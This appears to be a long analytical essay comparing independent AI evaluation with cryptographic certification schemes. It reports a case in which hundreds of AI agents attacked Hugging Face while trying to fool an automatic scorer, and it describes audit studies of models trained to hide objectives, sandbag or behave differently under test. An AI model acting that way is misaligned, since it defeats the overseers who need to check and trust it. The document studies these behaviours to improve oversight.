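All this is a good reason to distrust a developer's own test results, but it also weakens outside review, because an outside laboratory's tests have the same problems. Outsiders gain an advantage mainly when they can study records of a model's ordinary work, and they depend on the developer for those records.

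### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games in which the player has to work out the rules by experiment. The foundation that built it tested Astra with two different harnesses. A harness is the software around a model that controls, among other things, what the model can remember from one move to the next. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7 per cent with one harness and 99.9 per cent with the other.

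The "Standard" harness is the same for every company's model, and it let Astra carry forward only the notes it wrote. The "Provider Adapter" harness used OpenAI's own features for managing context, which kept the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condensed long histories instead of cutting them off. These features mattered more than the amount of reasoning, since Astra still scored 96.7 per cent on the adapter with its reasoning setting at "none".

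OpenAI put the 99.9 per cent figure in its launch announcement. TNW reports that the figure then spread in comparisons with the 7.8 per cent that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored on the Standard harness. The like-for-like comparison is 62.7 per cent with 7.8 per cent. That is still a very large improvement, but readers could make this comparison only because an outsider had run both versions and published the full table.

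But the outsider's test also had a fault, which the developer found. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) shows that the official harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Fixing both problems raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. OpenAI argued that the official score understated what customers get, because its own products use the better settings. The criticism was fair, and ARC Prize now reports both kinds of score.

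ARC-AGI-3 measures ability rather than safety, but the choice of harness can affect safety tests too. A developer advertising a model wants a high score, so it has reason to look for a better harness. When the test is for dangerous abilities, a low score is more convenient for the developer, and a harness with a poor memory would produce one. Outside evaluators can also make a model look safer than it is if they do too little elicitation, the effort to bring out the most a model can do.

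### METR's review of the gpt-oss experiments

In 2025 OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b, so that anyone could download the model and train it further. Before the release, the company trained the model as a malicious user might, to stop refusing requests and get better at biology and hacking. It wanted to see whether the model would then reach "High" capability, a danger threshold in OpenAI's safety policy. OpenAI asked outsiders to review these experiments rather than repeat them because, according to its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), few organisations outside the major AI companies have the infrastructure and expertise to run them.

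METR (2025) made 17 recommendations. OpenAI counted nine as adopted, while METR's table lists eight as implemented. OpenAI probably also counted one that METR classed as partially addressed.

Several of the changes concerned ProtocolQA, a test of whether a model can find errors in laboratory procedures. OpenAI's earlier model o3 had beaten the experts' level on the other three biology evaluations but not on this one, so a model's ProtocolQA result could strongly affect its classification. METR asked for extra checks on the test. An earlier version had overestimated performance, and OpenAI corrected it and reran all the models. OpenAI also strengthened its simulated attack by adding training data that resembled the test more closely. In response to another request, it published data that help readers tell whether a model is refusing to answer or is unable to.

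METR had less success when it asked what results would make a model count as High. OpenAI first answered that it used a holistic process. When METR asked again, OpenAI said that it had internal thresholds for biology and chemistry, registered in advance, but it did not share them. METR could therefore improve the measurements but could not check how OpenAI used them to reach a decision. OpenAI's model card reports that its internal safety advisers concluded that even the adversarially trained model did not reach High.

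The review was narrow in scope. OpenAI accepted only recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days, and METR did not attack the model itself or judge whether releasing the weights was wise. OpenAI also had the right to approve METR's account, and had METR remove a reference to differences between drafts of the research paper. METR's review of OpenAI's own work was useful, but it was a much weaker test than the attacks that cryptographers expect a cipher to survive.

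### Two reports on the Hugging Face incident

On 26 August 2026, OpenAI and a team of outsiders published separate reports on the break-in at Hugging Face. The outsiders' report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), described what they had learned in six days at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra were METR staff, and Ryan Greenblatt came from Redwood Research.

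The outside team's findings changed the public account of the incident. Earlier accounts had described one or two agents, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), but the team found that about 1,200 agents had been in contact with one another and about 700 had joined the attack. Press accounts had also described an attempt to steal the answers to a test, according to Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026). Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. This matters for prevention because locking away the answers would not have removed that motive.

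The reviewers learned as much as they did partly because they complained about their data. OpenAI had originally planned a two-day visit. For the first two visits, it supplied about 285 transcripts, picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the reviewers pointed out how incomplete these were, OpenAI invited them back for a third visit and gave them 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. Wijk and colleagues write that both return visits substantially deepened their understanding. A two-day review would have produced a worse report, and readers might not have known what it was missing.

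OpenAI's report covers matters that the outsiders could not examine, including the warnings in May and June, the company's response and its planned fixes. As Forlini notes, it omits the prompt that OpenAI's researchers gave the agents and the disturbing messages between agents that OpenAI staff had shown at the Black Hat security conference. OpenAI had set the outsiders' dates and agreed seven questions with them, none of which concerned its safeguards or its own investigation. The outsiders did not see OpenAI's report before publication. Readers therefore have an outside account of what the agents did, but must rely on OpenAI for what the company did, with some validation by CrowdStrike, a security firm that OpenAI brought in.

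The investigation also had a weakness with no counterpart in cryptography. The transcripts were too long for the three reviewers to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These agents made mistakes that the reviewers took a while to notice, and one summary did not make clear that an act was malicious. The reviewers found no sign of deliberate lying but were not confident they would have detected it. They could not question the model mainly responsible for the attack because OpenAI had deactivated it.

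### Where models differ from ciphers

Cryptographers largely agree that breaking a cipher means, roughly, recovering the key or the message with much less work than trying every key. AI has no such agreed definition. One evaluator might call Tern broken if it answers a single hacking request, and another only if the answer gives real help to someone who could not have managed alone. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds little consensus even on the scope of outside assessments or on what should happen with the results. One answer is for the parties to define a break in advance, as Ardley does with its 99 per cent. I think the definition would also have to be public.

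 OpenAI had thresholds for gpt-oss, but an outsider who does not know a threshold cannot show that a model has crossed it.

Secrecy is easier to defend for models than for ciphers. Publishing a cipher's design does little harm if the key stays secret, but publishing Tern's weights would give away the product and let anyone train out its refusals. So only a few people under contract can review the weights. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes to make up for the small number of reviewers by giving them employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents. METR carried out the first such assessment in March 2026. Reviewers with this access can examine logs and monitoring systems, which published weights would not reveal. But the public cannot check their work the way it can check an attack on a published cipher.

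Time is a harder problem. Researchers broke SIKE after 11 years of scrutiny of the protocol behind it. METR published its pre-release evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June 2026, and OpenAI began releasing Astra about ten weeks later, in early September. According to The Decoder, METR acknowledges that a full outside investigation of an incident like the one at Hugging Face could take weeks or months. Reviewers can save time by studying things that outlast a single model, such as a company's monitoring and its methods of assessing risk. METR, for instance, published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026. Its knowledge of Anthropic's methods probably carries over from one review to the next, but a new model can have abilities and faults that its predecessor lacked.

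Evaluators also have nothing like NIST's test vectors, because no official list pairs each request with the one safe reply. Two competent graders may disagree about whether an answer on network security helps attackers. Researchers can partly make up for this by building models with known faults. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* describes one that adds a particular label to computer code only when it believes it is in a test. Its makers knew how it should behave outside a test, so they could check whether a technique for suppressing test behaviour worked. Such models are useful for checking evaluators' methods, but they cannot show that Tern is free of a fault nobody thought to build.

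Finally, there are few qualified reviewers. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* finds that the capacity for rigorous outside evaluation is concentrated in a handful of well-resourced organisations. Cryptography also has few qualified reviewers in its most specialised areas, as SIKE showed. More funding should help, and METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. But METR staff took part in every review inside a company that this section has described, so any blind spot they share could affect all of those reviews.

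### How much of the argument survives

The cryptographers' case against self-assessment holds for AI. Developers have overestimated defences, misread warnings and published figures that outsiders could not reproduce, and they have commercial reasons to stop looking for problems too soon. Outside reviewers improved on the developer's account even with poor access.

The other half of the rule, that a system deserves trust once capable outsiders have tried and failed to break it, mostly does not hold for AI models. In the invented example about ciphers, ten independent teams reduced a 90 per cent chance of a fatal flaw to about 20 per cent. Suppose instead that 99 per cent of models have some wording that defeats their safeguards, which seems plausible given how badly the published defences did. Suppose also that only two teams examine each model, each with the same 70 per cent chance of missing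 a flaw as in the cipher example. If both teams fail to find one, the chance that the model has a flaw is still about 98 per cent (0.99 × 0.7² / (0.99 × 0.7² + 0.01)). Ten teams would reduce it to about 74 per cent, and the reduction would be smaller if the model hid the same behaviour from all of them.

A flaw that a reviewer finds is solid evidence, even if the visit was short or the team was small. A bank deciding whether to buy Tern should therefore give more weight to what the evaluator found, and whether Ardley fixed it, than to a statement that the evaluator found nothing.

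## How cryptographic products are certified, and what certification missed

Buyers of encryption products cannot wait ten years for code-breakers to attack each one. In 1995, the American and Canadian governments announced a substitute, in which private laboratories test a product and officials then decide whether to certify it. Before that, according to NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Cryptographic Module Validation Program Management Manual* (2024), every government office had to assess encryption products for itself, without standard requirements, and vendors had to support each office separately.

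NIST and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security run the program together and have certified more than 5,000 products. The current standard is Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS) 140-3. NIST calls the process "validation", but in ISO/IEC's vocabulary it is certification. Vendors accept it mainly because US federal agencies may use only certified products wherever they need encryption. Under NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program*, data encrypted with any other product counts as unprotected plaintext.

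### From a declared boundary to a certificate

The vendor first specifies a cryptographic module, which may be a chip, a circuit board or a software library, and draws a boundary around it. The certificate covers only what is inside that boundary. The vendor also supplies the information for a public security policy, which describes what the module does and how to run it, and then picks an accredited laboratory.

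The laboratory tests the module against an international standard with requirements in 11 areas, such as physical security and the handling of keys. A companion standard breaks these into statements that must be true of the module. According to NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Management Manual* (2025), each statement comes with a list of evidence the vendor must provide and checks the tester must make. Testers can read the source code as well as the documentation. If the module fails a requirement, the laboratory may help the vendor fix the problem before sending anything to the government. Buyers therefore see that a module passed but not what was wrong with it at first, which would often be more informative.

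Next, the laboratory submits its report with a signed letter recommending certification. NIST's *Modules In Process* describes the next stages. NIST collects a fee, and officials check the package for obvious gaps. Reviewers then study it and send comments to the laboratory, which may have to test again. After both sides make a final check, officials issue a certificate number and add the module to a public list. The laboratory gathers the evidence and the government makes the decision, much as ISO/IEC recommend.

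Certificate 5581, for example, covers the Go Cryptographic Module, a library for programs written in the Go language. NIST lists it as active, at security level 1, until 12 November 2031. According to the entry, the certificate applies only when the module runs in its approved mode, and it gives no assurance about the strength of keys that come from outside the module. If a programmer generated keys from the time of day, as in the earlier example, and passed them to this library, the encryption would be worthless even though the module is certified.

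A certificate also covers particular versions, so buyers have to check that they have the right one. Ryan Hurst, a security engineer who has compiled the public certification records, writes in *When can regulated systems move to post-quantum cryptography?* (2026) that the security policy names the operating environments in which the laboratory tested the module, and that the same software on a different operating-system kernel is outside the tested configuration. Under some conditions the vendor may affirm that the module still works there, but the buyer is then relying on the vendor's word again.

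Some customers may not use the certified configuration they paid for. 808bits' *FIPS 140-3 is not a security guarantee, and auditors know it* (2026), an unsigned blog post, repeats a sales engineer's claim that over 90 per cent of customers who buy his company's certified key-storage hardware turn off its approved mode. This is hearsay about one vendor, but anyone relying on a certificate should ask which mode is running.

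### Known-answer tests

In a known-answer test, the laboratory runs test vectors (inputs with known outputs) through the module and checks that the results match. Suppose the standard cipher moved every letter forward by the number in the key. With key 3, the module would pass if it turned CAT into FDW.

Suppose the programmer forgot to start again at A after Z. CAT still becomes FDW, but ZOO, which should become CRR, comes out as "]RR", because the character three places after Z in the usual computer character set is a square bracket. A tester who tried only CAT would miss the bug. More test words would catch it, and official tests of real ciphers use many inputs.

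Even a perfect set of known-answer tests cannot reveal a side channel or a guessable key, because the output is correct either way. Modules have to repeat some of these tests on themselves while in use, which helps detect damage or tampering but misses the same flaws.

### Security levels

FIPS 140-3 has four security levels. A software library with no physical protection can meet level 1. Level 2 requires that tampering leave evidence, such as a broken seal on the case, and that operators log in by role, according to WinMagic (2026), a vendor announcing its own certificates. Level 3 requires strong protection against tampering and a check of each operator's identity, according to Crypto4A (2026), another vendor. Level 4 hardware must detect an intrusion from any direction and erase its keys. It must also protect against abnormal voltages and temperatures, which attackers use to make chips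 malfunction.

The levels indicate which protections a module must have, not how long anyone spent trying to defeat them. A level 3 module could have a worse flaw in its algorithms than a level 1 module.

### How the laboratories are examined

A laboratory must be accredited by NVLAP, an American accreditation program. Under NIST's 2025 manual, at least two testers must pass an exam of about a hundred questions, which they retake every four years. Assessors spend two or three days at the laboratory, which must also test a sample module and report on it. The assessors return after the first year and every two years after that, and can visit unannounced in between.

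After its first year, a laboratory must submit at least two test reports a year or risk losing its accreditation. This rule is useful because a laboratory that rarely tests anything may lose its skill even if its paperwork stays in order.

Laboratories also receive penalty points for bad work. Basic errors in a submission add one point, while a security flaw that would usually require a change to the module's code, or a deliberate misrepresentation of the module, can add five. Points can apply even if the flaw is discovered after certification. At 12 points within two years, the officials recommend suspension. This gives a laboratory that wants to please its customers some reason to be strict with them, although two serious failures in two years would not on their own trigger the recommendation.

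### Queues and the end of FIPS 140-2

NIST's *Modules In Process List* contained 183 modules on 20 November 2026, down from 198 on 10 September, according to sec-certs' *Modules In Process*, an unofficial tracker. NIST gives the date each module entered its current stage but no average wait. The modules that officials were actively reviewing had all entered that stage on or after 30 July. But four sets of SK hynix storage drives had been waiting for review since 2025, one of them since August of that year.

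Modules can spend months in review after laboratory testing. An Intel module had been on the list for about 341 days by May 2026, 250 of them waiting for review to begin (sec-certs, *FIPS 140 MIP entry*). SafeLogic, a vendor, submitted a module on 19 May 2026 (Archer, 2026, *CryptoComply 140-3 FIPS Provider with PQC Submitted to CMVP*), and six months later officials and the laboratory were still resolving comments. Hurst calculates that OpenSSL 3.5 got its certificate about 19 months after its release in April 2025.

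The queue used to be longer, and officials shortened it partly by checking less. By February 2024, only 19 modules had completed the FIPS 140-3 process, according to Corsec's *Resolution on the CMVP's FIPS 140 Queue*. The program then offered interim certificates, valid for two years instead of five, to modules already waiting. NIST says these certificates greatly sped up the work. The testing laboratory atsec wrote in *Final Call to Submit for Interim Validation* that the review behind them was less rigorous and so gave less assurance. Buyers could at least recognize these certificates by their shorter validity.

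Certificates under the previous standard, FIPS 140-2, moved to a "historical" list on 21 September 2026 (Ivezic, *FIPS 140-2 Sunset*, 2026), though NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Transition Effort* gives both 21 and 22 September as the date. Agencies may keep using historical modules in existing systems but not in new ones. If NIST revokes a certificate, they have to stop using the module. The distinction is sensible, since an old certificate does not mean that anyone has found a flaw. The move still caused trouble for organisations that depended on the active list. In *Use of “Historical” FIPS modules* (2026), the US Election Assistance Commission (EAC), which certifies voting systems, treats the change as a challenge for its own testing.

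New systems now have to choose from a smaller set of certified products. Hurst counted 854 FIPS 140-3 records in December 2026, of which only 23 covered either of the two main quantum-resistant algorithms, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Web browsers were already using quantum-resistant key exchange, so users who must buy certified products are behind the general public in quantum resistance.

### Common Criteria

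Under FIPS 140-3 the government decides what a module must do, while Common Criteria, an international scheme used for many kinds of security product, leaves more of this to the vendor. The vendor writes a "security target", which can be based on a published template for that type of product. It states what the product protects, against which threats and under what assumptions about its surroundings. The certificate gives an Evaluation Assurance Level (EAL) from 1 to 7 for how thoroughly the evaluator checked those claims. A plus sign after the number means extra requirements, often including a harder search for vulnerabilities.

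Buyers often look at the assurance level and skip the security target. Microsoft's Windows 2000 received EAL4 in 2002 against requirements written for organisations with cooperative users, where the main threats were accidents and casual snooping. The evaluation may have been sound, but it was poor evidence that Windows could withstand a determined attacker on the internet. Ardley could exploit this by claiming only that Tern refuses hacking requests from well-meaning users who ask once, and then paying for a very thorough check of that claim.

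### Heartbleed was outside the boundary

Heartbleed, the missing length check that exposed the memory of web servers until 2014, was in the part of OpenSSL that manages connections. OpenSSL's certified module contained only the cryptographic algorithms, so the laboratory did not have to examine the faulty code and the certificate did not cover it.

But the two parts shared memory, so an attacker who exploited Heartbleed could read private keys that the certified module was using. A server could therefore run the module exactly as its certificate required and still leak its keys.

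If OpenSSL had drawn a wider boundary, the laboratory would have had a chance to find the bug, but the repair would have been harder. Because the faulty code was outside the boundary, OpenSSL could fix it immediately without changing the certified module. If it had been inside, the corrected version would have needed a new review while attackers were already exploiting the flaw.

### Dual_EC_DRBG was a flaw in the standard

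In 2006 NIST approved Dual_EC_DRBG, a generator of random-looking numbers, for use in certified products. It relies on two published points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve. At each step the generator multiplies Q by a secret number s and outputs most of the digits of the result. It also multiplies P by s and derives its next secret from that.

Suppose the person who chose the points secretly knows a number e such that P = eQ. That person sees an output and guesses the few missing digits, which gives sQ. Multiplying by e gives e(sQ) = s(eQ) = sP, which gives the generator's next secret. That person can then predict all later output, and any encryption keys a program makes from it, while the output looks random to everyone else.

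Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft pointed out this possibility publicly in 2007. They could not show that anybody knew e, and NIST kept the generator. In 2013, press reports based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden suggested that the National Security Agency had planted the weakness. NIST then advised against using Dual_EC_DRBG and dropped it from its recommendations the following year.

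More careful laboratory testing could not have protected buyers. Laboratories checked modules against known answers that came from the same standard, so a module with the weakness still gave the right answers. Vendors who wanted the generator certified even had to use the published points. But because the points were public, two outsiders could warn of the weakness six years before NIST acted.

### ROCA and EUCLEAK were in certified chips

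The failures hardest to excuse are flaws in the component that an evaluator had examined. Two of the best known, ROCA and EUCLEAK, were in software that the German company Infineon supplied with its security chips. 808bits lists both among flaws that reached customers in FIPS-certified products.

ROCA affected keys for RSA, a widely used method of encryption and digital signature. An RSA key depends on two large secret prime numbers, and its public half contains their product. To save time, Infineon's software chose only primes of a special form. This left a recognisable pattern in the public key and gave an attacker far fewer primes to consider. Researchers, mostly at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic, disclosed the flaw in 2017. They found it through work comparing large numbers of keys from different devices. Affected keys encrypted and decrypted correctly, so checking that each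 key worked would not have exposed the flaw.

EUCLEAK is a side channel in Infineon's code for ECDSA, another signature method. Each signature uses a fresh secret number, k, and the chip has to calculate its inverse, the number that gives 1 when multiplied by k in ECDSA's arithmetic. The time this took varied slightly with the numbers involved. Thomas Roche and his colleagues at the security laboratory NinjaLab measured the chip's electromagnetic emissions and recovered the information needed to find k. An attacker who knows k for one signature can calculate the private key, d. The signature consists of two public numbers, r and s, with s = (h + rd)/k, where h is a fingerprint of the signed message. So d = (sk − h)/r, again in ECDSA's arithmetic, and the attacker can make a working copy of the key.

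Roche's team demonstrated the attack on a YubiKey 5, a small device used to log in to accounts. Because the YubiKey's software is closed, they first learned how the Infineon code worked on a similar chip in a more open product. The attack requires physical access to the device, so it can't be carried out remotely, but people buy secure chips mainly to resist attackers who have the device.

The flaw had gone undetected for 14 years, through about 80 Common Criteria evaluations of the most demanding kind. If each evaluation had been an independent attempt with a 30 per cent chance of finding it, as in the earlier example, the chance that all 80 would miss it would be about one in 2.5 trillion (0.7⁸⁰). The evaluations were evidently far from independent. Evaluators probably reused earlier results for the same code and looked for similar kinds of leak.

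Roche recalls in *EUCLEAK* that NinjaLab had already published an attack in 2021 on security chips from another manufacturer, NXP, which made it possible to clone Google's Titan security key. Those chips also had Common Criteria certificates. In *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks*, Kondziela (2025) describes work at the security company NCC Group that began with a request to duplicate the EUCLEAK result.

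Certification has also caused a flaw. In 2019 Yubico, which makes the YubiKey, disclosed that just after starting up, some of its FIPS-certified keys produced numbers less random than they should have been. This happened because data left over from the self-tests that the standard required had got into the store of random numbers. As 808bits points out, the certified product was weaker than the ordinary model.

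These cases show that a certificate does not prove a product is free of serious flaws, but they cannot show how well certification works overall. A flaw that a laboratory catches before release does not become well known, and vendors have no reason to advertise it. Even 808bits, despite its complaints, credits the FIPS program with driving a generation of worthless encryption products off the market.

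### The certified version or the corrected one

A vendor that changes a certified module without a new review invalidates the module's certificate, according to NIST's 2025 manual. This rule makes sense because a vendor could otherwise certify one program and sell another, but it also applies to repairs.

NIST's *Archived Notices* records that from October 2018 the government charged vendors $8,000 to review a new level 1 module, $10,000 for higher levels and $4,000 for some modified modules. These figures date from the old standard and exclude the laboratory's bill, which can be significant according to a conference talk by Lawlor (2025). Delay is probably a bigger burden than fees for most vendors. NIST's 2024 manual provides separate routes for published vulnerabilities and for changes that do not affect security, so a small repair does not have to repeat the whole process.

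Suppose someone publishes a flaw in a certified module and the vendor corrects it within a week. A federal agency that waits for the new certificate keeps using a module that attackers know how to exploit. If the agency installs the correction at once, its data counts as unencrypted under NIST's rule until the certificate arrives. Most security staff would rightly prefer the correction, since a certificate does not stop an attacker. A good scheme should let them install it without breaking the rules.

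Vendors may also leave known faults unfixed. In 2013 the OpenSSL project disclosed that Dual_EC_DRBG did not work in its certified module, although it had passed the tests. Apparently nobody had noticed because nobody used it. The project decided not to fix the bug, partly because changing a certified module was so expensive. The decision was harmless, and even lucky, because the bug prevented people from using a generator that was itself flawed.

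A fix for a chip may have to go through several companies. heise online's *EUCLEAK* reports that after EUCLEAK, some products certified by Germany's Federal Office for Information Security needed new certificates because they met the criteria only with updated software. Users cannot update the software on a YubiKey, so they could get the fix only by replacing the device. Ordinary software has a similar problem when a manufacturer builds a cryptographic library into its product. Hurst notes that updating the library elsewhere on the computer does not update the copy in that product, so the customer has to wait for the manufacturer to do it.

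Vendors that release new versions quickly get certificates for versions they are about to replace. Amazon's AWS-LC 4 library received its certificates in November 2026, when version 5 had been under review since late October. AI developers change their products even more often, so an AI scheme that copied the FIPS rule unchanged would mostly certify models that customers no longer use.

### What an AI scheme could borrow

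Despite its failures, the FIPS program has several features that AI evaluation mostly lacks, the simplest being a declared boundary. If Ardley declared one, buyers could see whether a certificate for Tern covered the filters and system prompt or only the weights. Ardley would face the same dilemma as OpenSSL in drawing it. A narrow boundary would exclude the filters that produce many of Tern's refusals, but with a wide one, almost every update would change the certified product.

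When requirements are public, people outside the scheme can find mistakes in them, as Shumow and Ferguson did. OpenAI kept its danger thresholds for gpt-oss private, so outsiders could not criticize them in this way. Public requirements also need regular maintenance. NIST's *FIPS 140-3 IG and RFG Announcements* lists and describes four rounds of changes to the official guidance in 2026 alone.

Accrediting AI evaluators would provide an outside check on their competence, and a reviewing authority could reject their reports. Evaluators rarely face either now. The authority needs enough staff, because if reviews take a year, it will be under pressure to make them less thorough, as the FIPS program did in 2024.

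Anyone, such as a competitor or an academic, can also challenge a FIPS certificate by sending the officials a signed, technical complaint that the module fails a particular requirement. The officials forward the complaint to the laboratory that tested the module for its opinion, then make their own decision. An AI scheme should include the same right to complain, but a different evaluator should give the first opinion, since the original one would be judging its own work.

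No scheme of this kind can replace attackers who work outside it. ROCA and EUCLEAK came from researchers who could study devices and keys for as long as they liked, without the vendor's permission or a contractual deadline. People who want to test Tern depend on Ardley's servers, and Ardley can close their accounts if it dislikes what they are doing. A certificate for Tern would be worth more if keeping it required Ardley to let outside researchers continue their work and publish what they found.

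## How to establish who is competent to evaluate AI models

If an evaluator examines Tern and finds nothing wrong, the bank cannot tell whether Tern is sound or the evaluator is bad at the job. The evaluator may not know either, because people who miss a flaw usually get no sign that it was there. Evaluators can therefore overrate themselves for much the same reason cipher designers do.

A scheme can judge evaluators in advance by their staff's qualifications, an inspection of their procedures, the flaws they have found before, or their performance on models with known flaws. These methods measure different things, and a weak evaluator can game all of them to some extent.

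### Credentials

Degrees, exams and years of experience show what a person has studied or worked on. They are easy to check and screen out people with no relevant background, but there is no standard training for evaluating AI models. Testing Ardley's claim about hacking requests, for example, requires knowledge of statistics and of how people break into computers, as well as practice in getting models to do what their makers trained them not to do. A doctorate in machine learning may provide only a little of each.

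Evaluators can make mistakes on the statistics alone. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* points out that a model can answer the same input differently each time, so a single test run is not conclusive. Fathom sponsored California's law on evaluators and has an interest in making the job sound hard, but it is right about this.

An evaluator can look more qualified than it is by naming a well-known professor in its proposal and leaving the testing to junior staff. Readers often cannot even check the names. *Audit Cards* (2025) found that most of the evaluation reports it examined leave out the auditors' backgrounds and conflicts of interest. A scheme could easily fix this by requiring each certificate to list who did the work and what qualified them to do it.

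### Accreditation and the ISO standards

Accreditation measures whether an organisation has suitable procedures and follows them. An AI scheme could draw on three international standards, which cover different kinds of organisation.

ISO/IEC 17025, a standard for testing laboratories, requires a laboratory to show that its methods suit their purpose, estimate the uncertainty of its results, and keep records good enough for someone to repeat the test. If an evaluator accredited to test Tern's refusals reported a figure of 99 per cent, it would also have to estimate how much that figure might change with another sample of requests. Accreditation covers only the kinds of test it lists, so a laboratory accredited for refusal tests would have no recognised competence in other areas, such as biological risk.

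ISO/IEC 17065 covers bodies that certify products, processes or services. Its most useful rule for AI is that the people who carry out an evaluation must not also decide on the certificate. A tester who has spent six weeks evaluating Tern may be too attached to their conclusions to notice a gap in them.

ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, is for bodies that certify a company's AI management system, meaning its policies, responsibilities and procedures for assessing risk, against another standard, ISO/IEC 42001. An auditor competent to do this can establish whether Ardley has a process for approving changes to Tern's filters, but may not know how to get hacking instructions out of Tern. Of the standards discussed here, ISO/IEC 42006 sounds the most relevant to AI and is the easiest to misread. A buyer who sees "ISO certified" on Ardley's website could easily think the certificate covers the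 model rather than the company's management system.

An accredited laboratory can still follow useless procedures perfectly. It could try the same out-of-date jailbreaks on every model, keep excellent records and calculate its uncertainties correctly. Formally recognised laboratories carried out the roughly 80 evaluations that missed EUCLEAK. ISO/IEC 17025 partly addresses this by requiring laboratories to compare their results with other laboratories' where they can. In chemistry, an organiser often sends every laboratory the same sample and checks their answers, which is close to the blind tests described below.

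### What AEF-1 covers

AEF-1 is a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations. SecureBio, a member, helped write the standard and has adopted it. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) describes AEF-1 as a set of minimum conditions for a particular evaluation. Evaluators must at least be able to send the model whatever queries they like, and ideally they can study its internals. They also need enough time, enough computing power to explore and repeat tests, control over the scope and methods, and freedom in how they present the results. The standard also covers openness about methods.

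AEF-1's conditions stop a developer from obstructing a good evaluator, but they do not identify one. An incompetent team with full access and six months could meet every condition. AEF-1 is therefore best used alongside some test of competence. Both are needed because a good team with poor access will also miss things.

### Track record

A track record is probably the best way to judge evaluators by their past work. It shows whether an evaluator has found real flaws, and it is hard to fake when other people can reproduce the discovery. Cryptographers similarly trust people who have broken cryptographic systems.

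A count of the flaws a firm has found is hard to interpret without knowing how many there were to find. Suppose a firm advertises that it found flaws in 20 models. If each model had a thousand flaws that anyone could have found in an afternoon, the record means little, and nobody knows how many serious ones the firm missed. The firm can raise its count by choosing easy targets or by reporting ten variants of one jailbreak as ten discoveries. It can also keep advertising the discoveries after the people who made them have left.

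Secrecy also distorts evaluators' track records. An evaluator who found a serious flaw under a non-disclosure agreement may be unable to mention it, and a newcomer who has never had access to a developer's models has nothing to report. A scheme that relied only on track records would mostly reward evaluators for having had access in the past.

### A blind test with a planted objective

A blind test measures evaluators' skill directly. One group trains a flaw into a model, and another group tries to find it without knowing what it is. The best-known example is *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic.

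Marks and colleagues first needed a model with a hidden aim. Developers often train a model with a reward model, a second program that scores answers, and the model learns to produce answers that score well. If the reward model's scoring has odd biases, the model can learn to exploit them at the user's expense. Marks and colleagues invented 52 such biases, including one that favors chocolate in recipes, even where it does not belong. They trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on made-up documents describing these biases, then trained it to exploit most of them.

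The model also began exploiting preferences it had only read about, which suggested that it had learned a general aim of pleasing reward models and not just a list of habits. The researchers then trained it not to admit to this aim when asked.

Four teams had three days to investigate the model. They knew that something might be wrong with it but not what. Three teams had the weights and the training data, and all three found its hidden objective. The fourth could only exchange messages with the model, as a customer would, and did not find it.

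The successful teams searched the training data for suspicious themes and tried wordings that might expose the model's hidden behavior. They also used sparse autoencoders, tools that break a model's internal activity into components that people can try to label. If a component responds to text about reward models, for instance, investigators can search the training data for that topic.

Only one team had restricted access, and it might have failed anyway, so the result does not establish that access matters more than skill. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) mentions a later test by Taylor and colleagues that fits the same pattern, in which investigators limited to conversation could not identify models that were deliberately underperforming. Anyone who sets a competence test should therefore state what access it allows, because an evaluator who passed with the weights and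 training data has not shown that it can do the job through conversation alone.

### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

Tests with human teams are slow, and no team can take the same test twice, because participants learn the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the teams with an AI agent and built many more models for it to investigate. They started with Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model, and gave each copy one of 14 behaviours. One model praises everything Anthropic researchers show it but treats other people normally. Another subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions.

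Sheshadri and colleagues taught each of the 14 behaviours in two ways, by training on either example conversations or documents that described the model behaving that way. They also used two methods to train the models not to confess, which made 56 models (14 × 2 × 2). The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It gave ten guesses at the end of each run, and they counted the run as a success if any guess was right.

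The agent succeeded 35.5 per cent of the time with ordinary conversation alone and 58 per cent with its best tool. The tool had a helper model write varied openings of text for the model under investigation to continue outside the usual chat format. This sometimes revealed things that the model hid in conversation.

The results also show that competence is hard to infer from a few examples. Using conversation alone, the agent identified models with a strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but models that agreed with users' mistakes in only 17 of 64. An evaluator that seems excellent at detecting one flaw may be poor at detecting another, so a fair test needs many kinds of flaw.

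How a flaw was trained into a model also affects the results. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded 51.3 per cent of the time on the easiest group of models and 22.2 per cent on the hardest, although both groups had the same 14 behaviours. An examiner could therefore raise or lower the pass rate just by changing the training method.

A long list of techniques is also weak evidence of competence. In two thirds of the runs that offered a basic version of the text-continuation tool, the agent never used it. A tool meant to make models more honest reduced the agent's success rate to 22.3 per cent, because models often reported faults they did not have and the agent wasted time on them. Human experts may use their tools better than this agent did, but a regulator should still ask what an applicant has found with its tools before giving it credit for having them.

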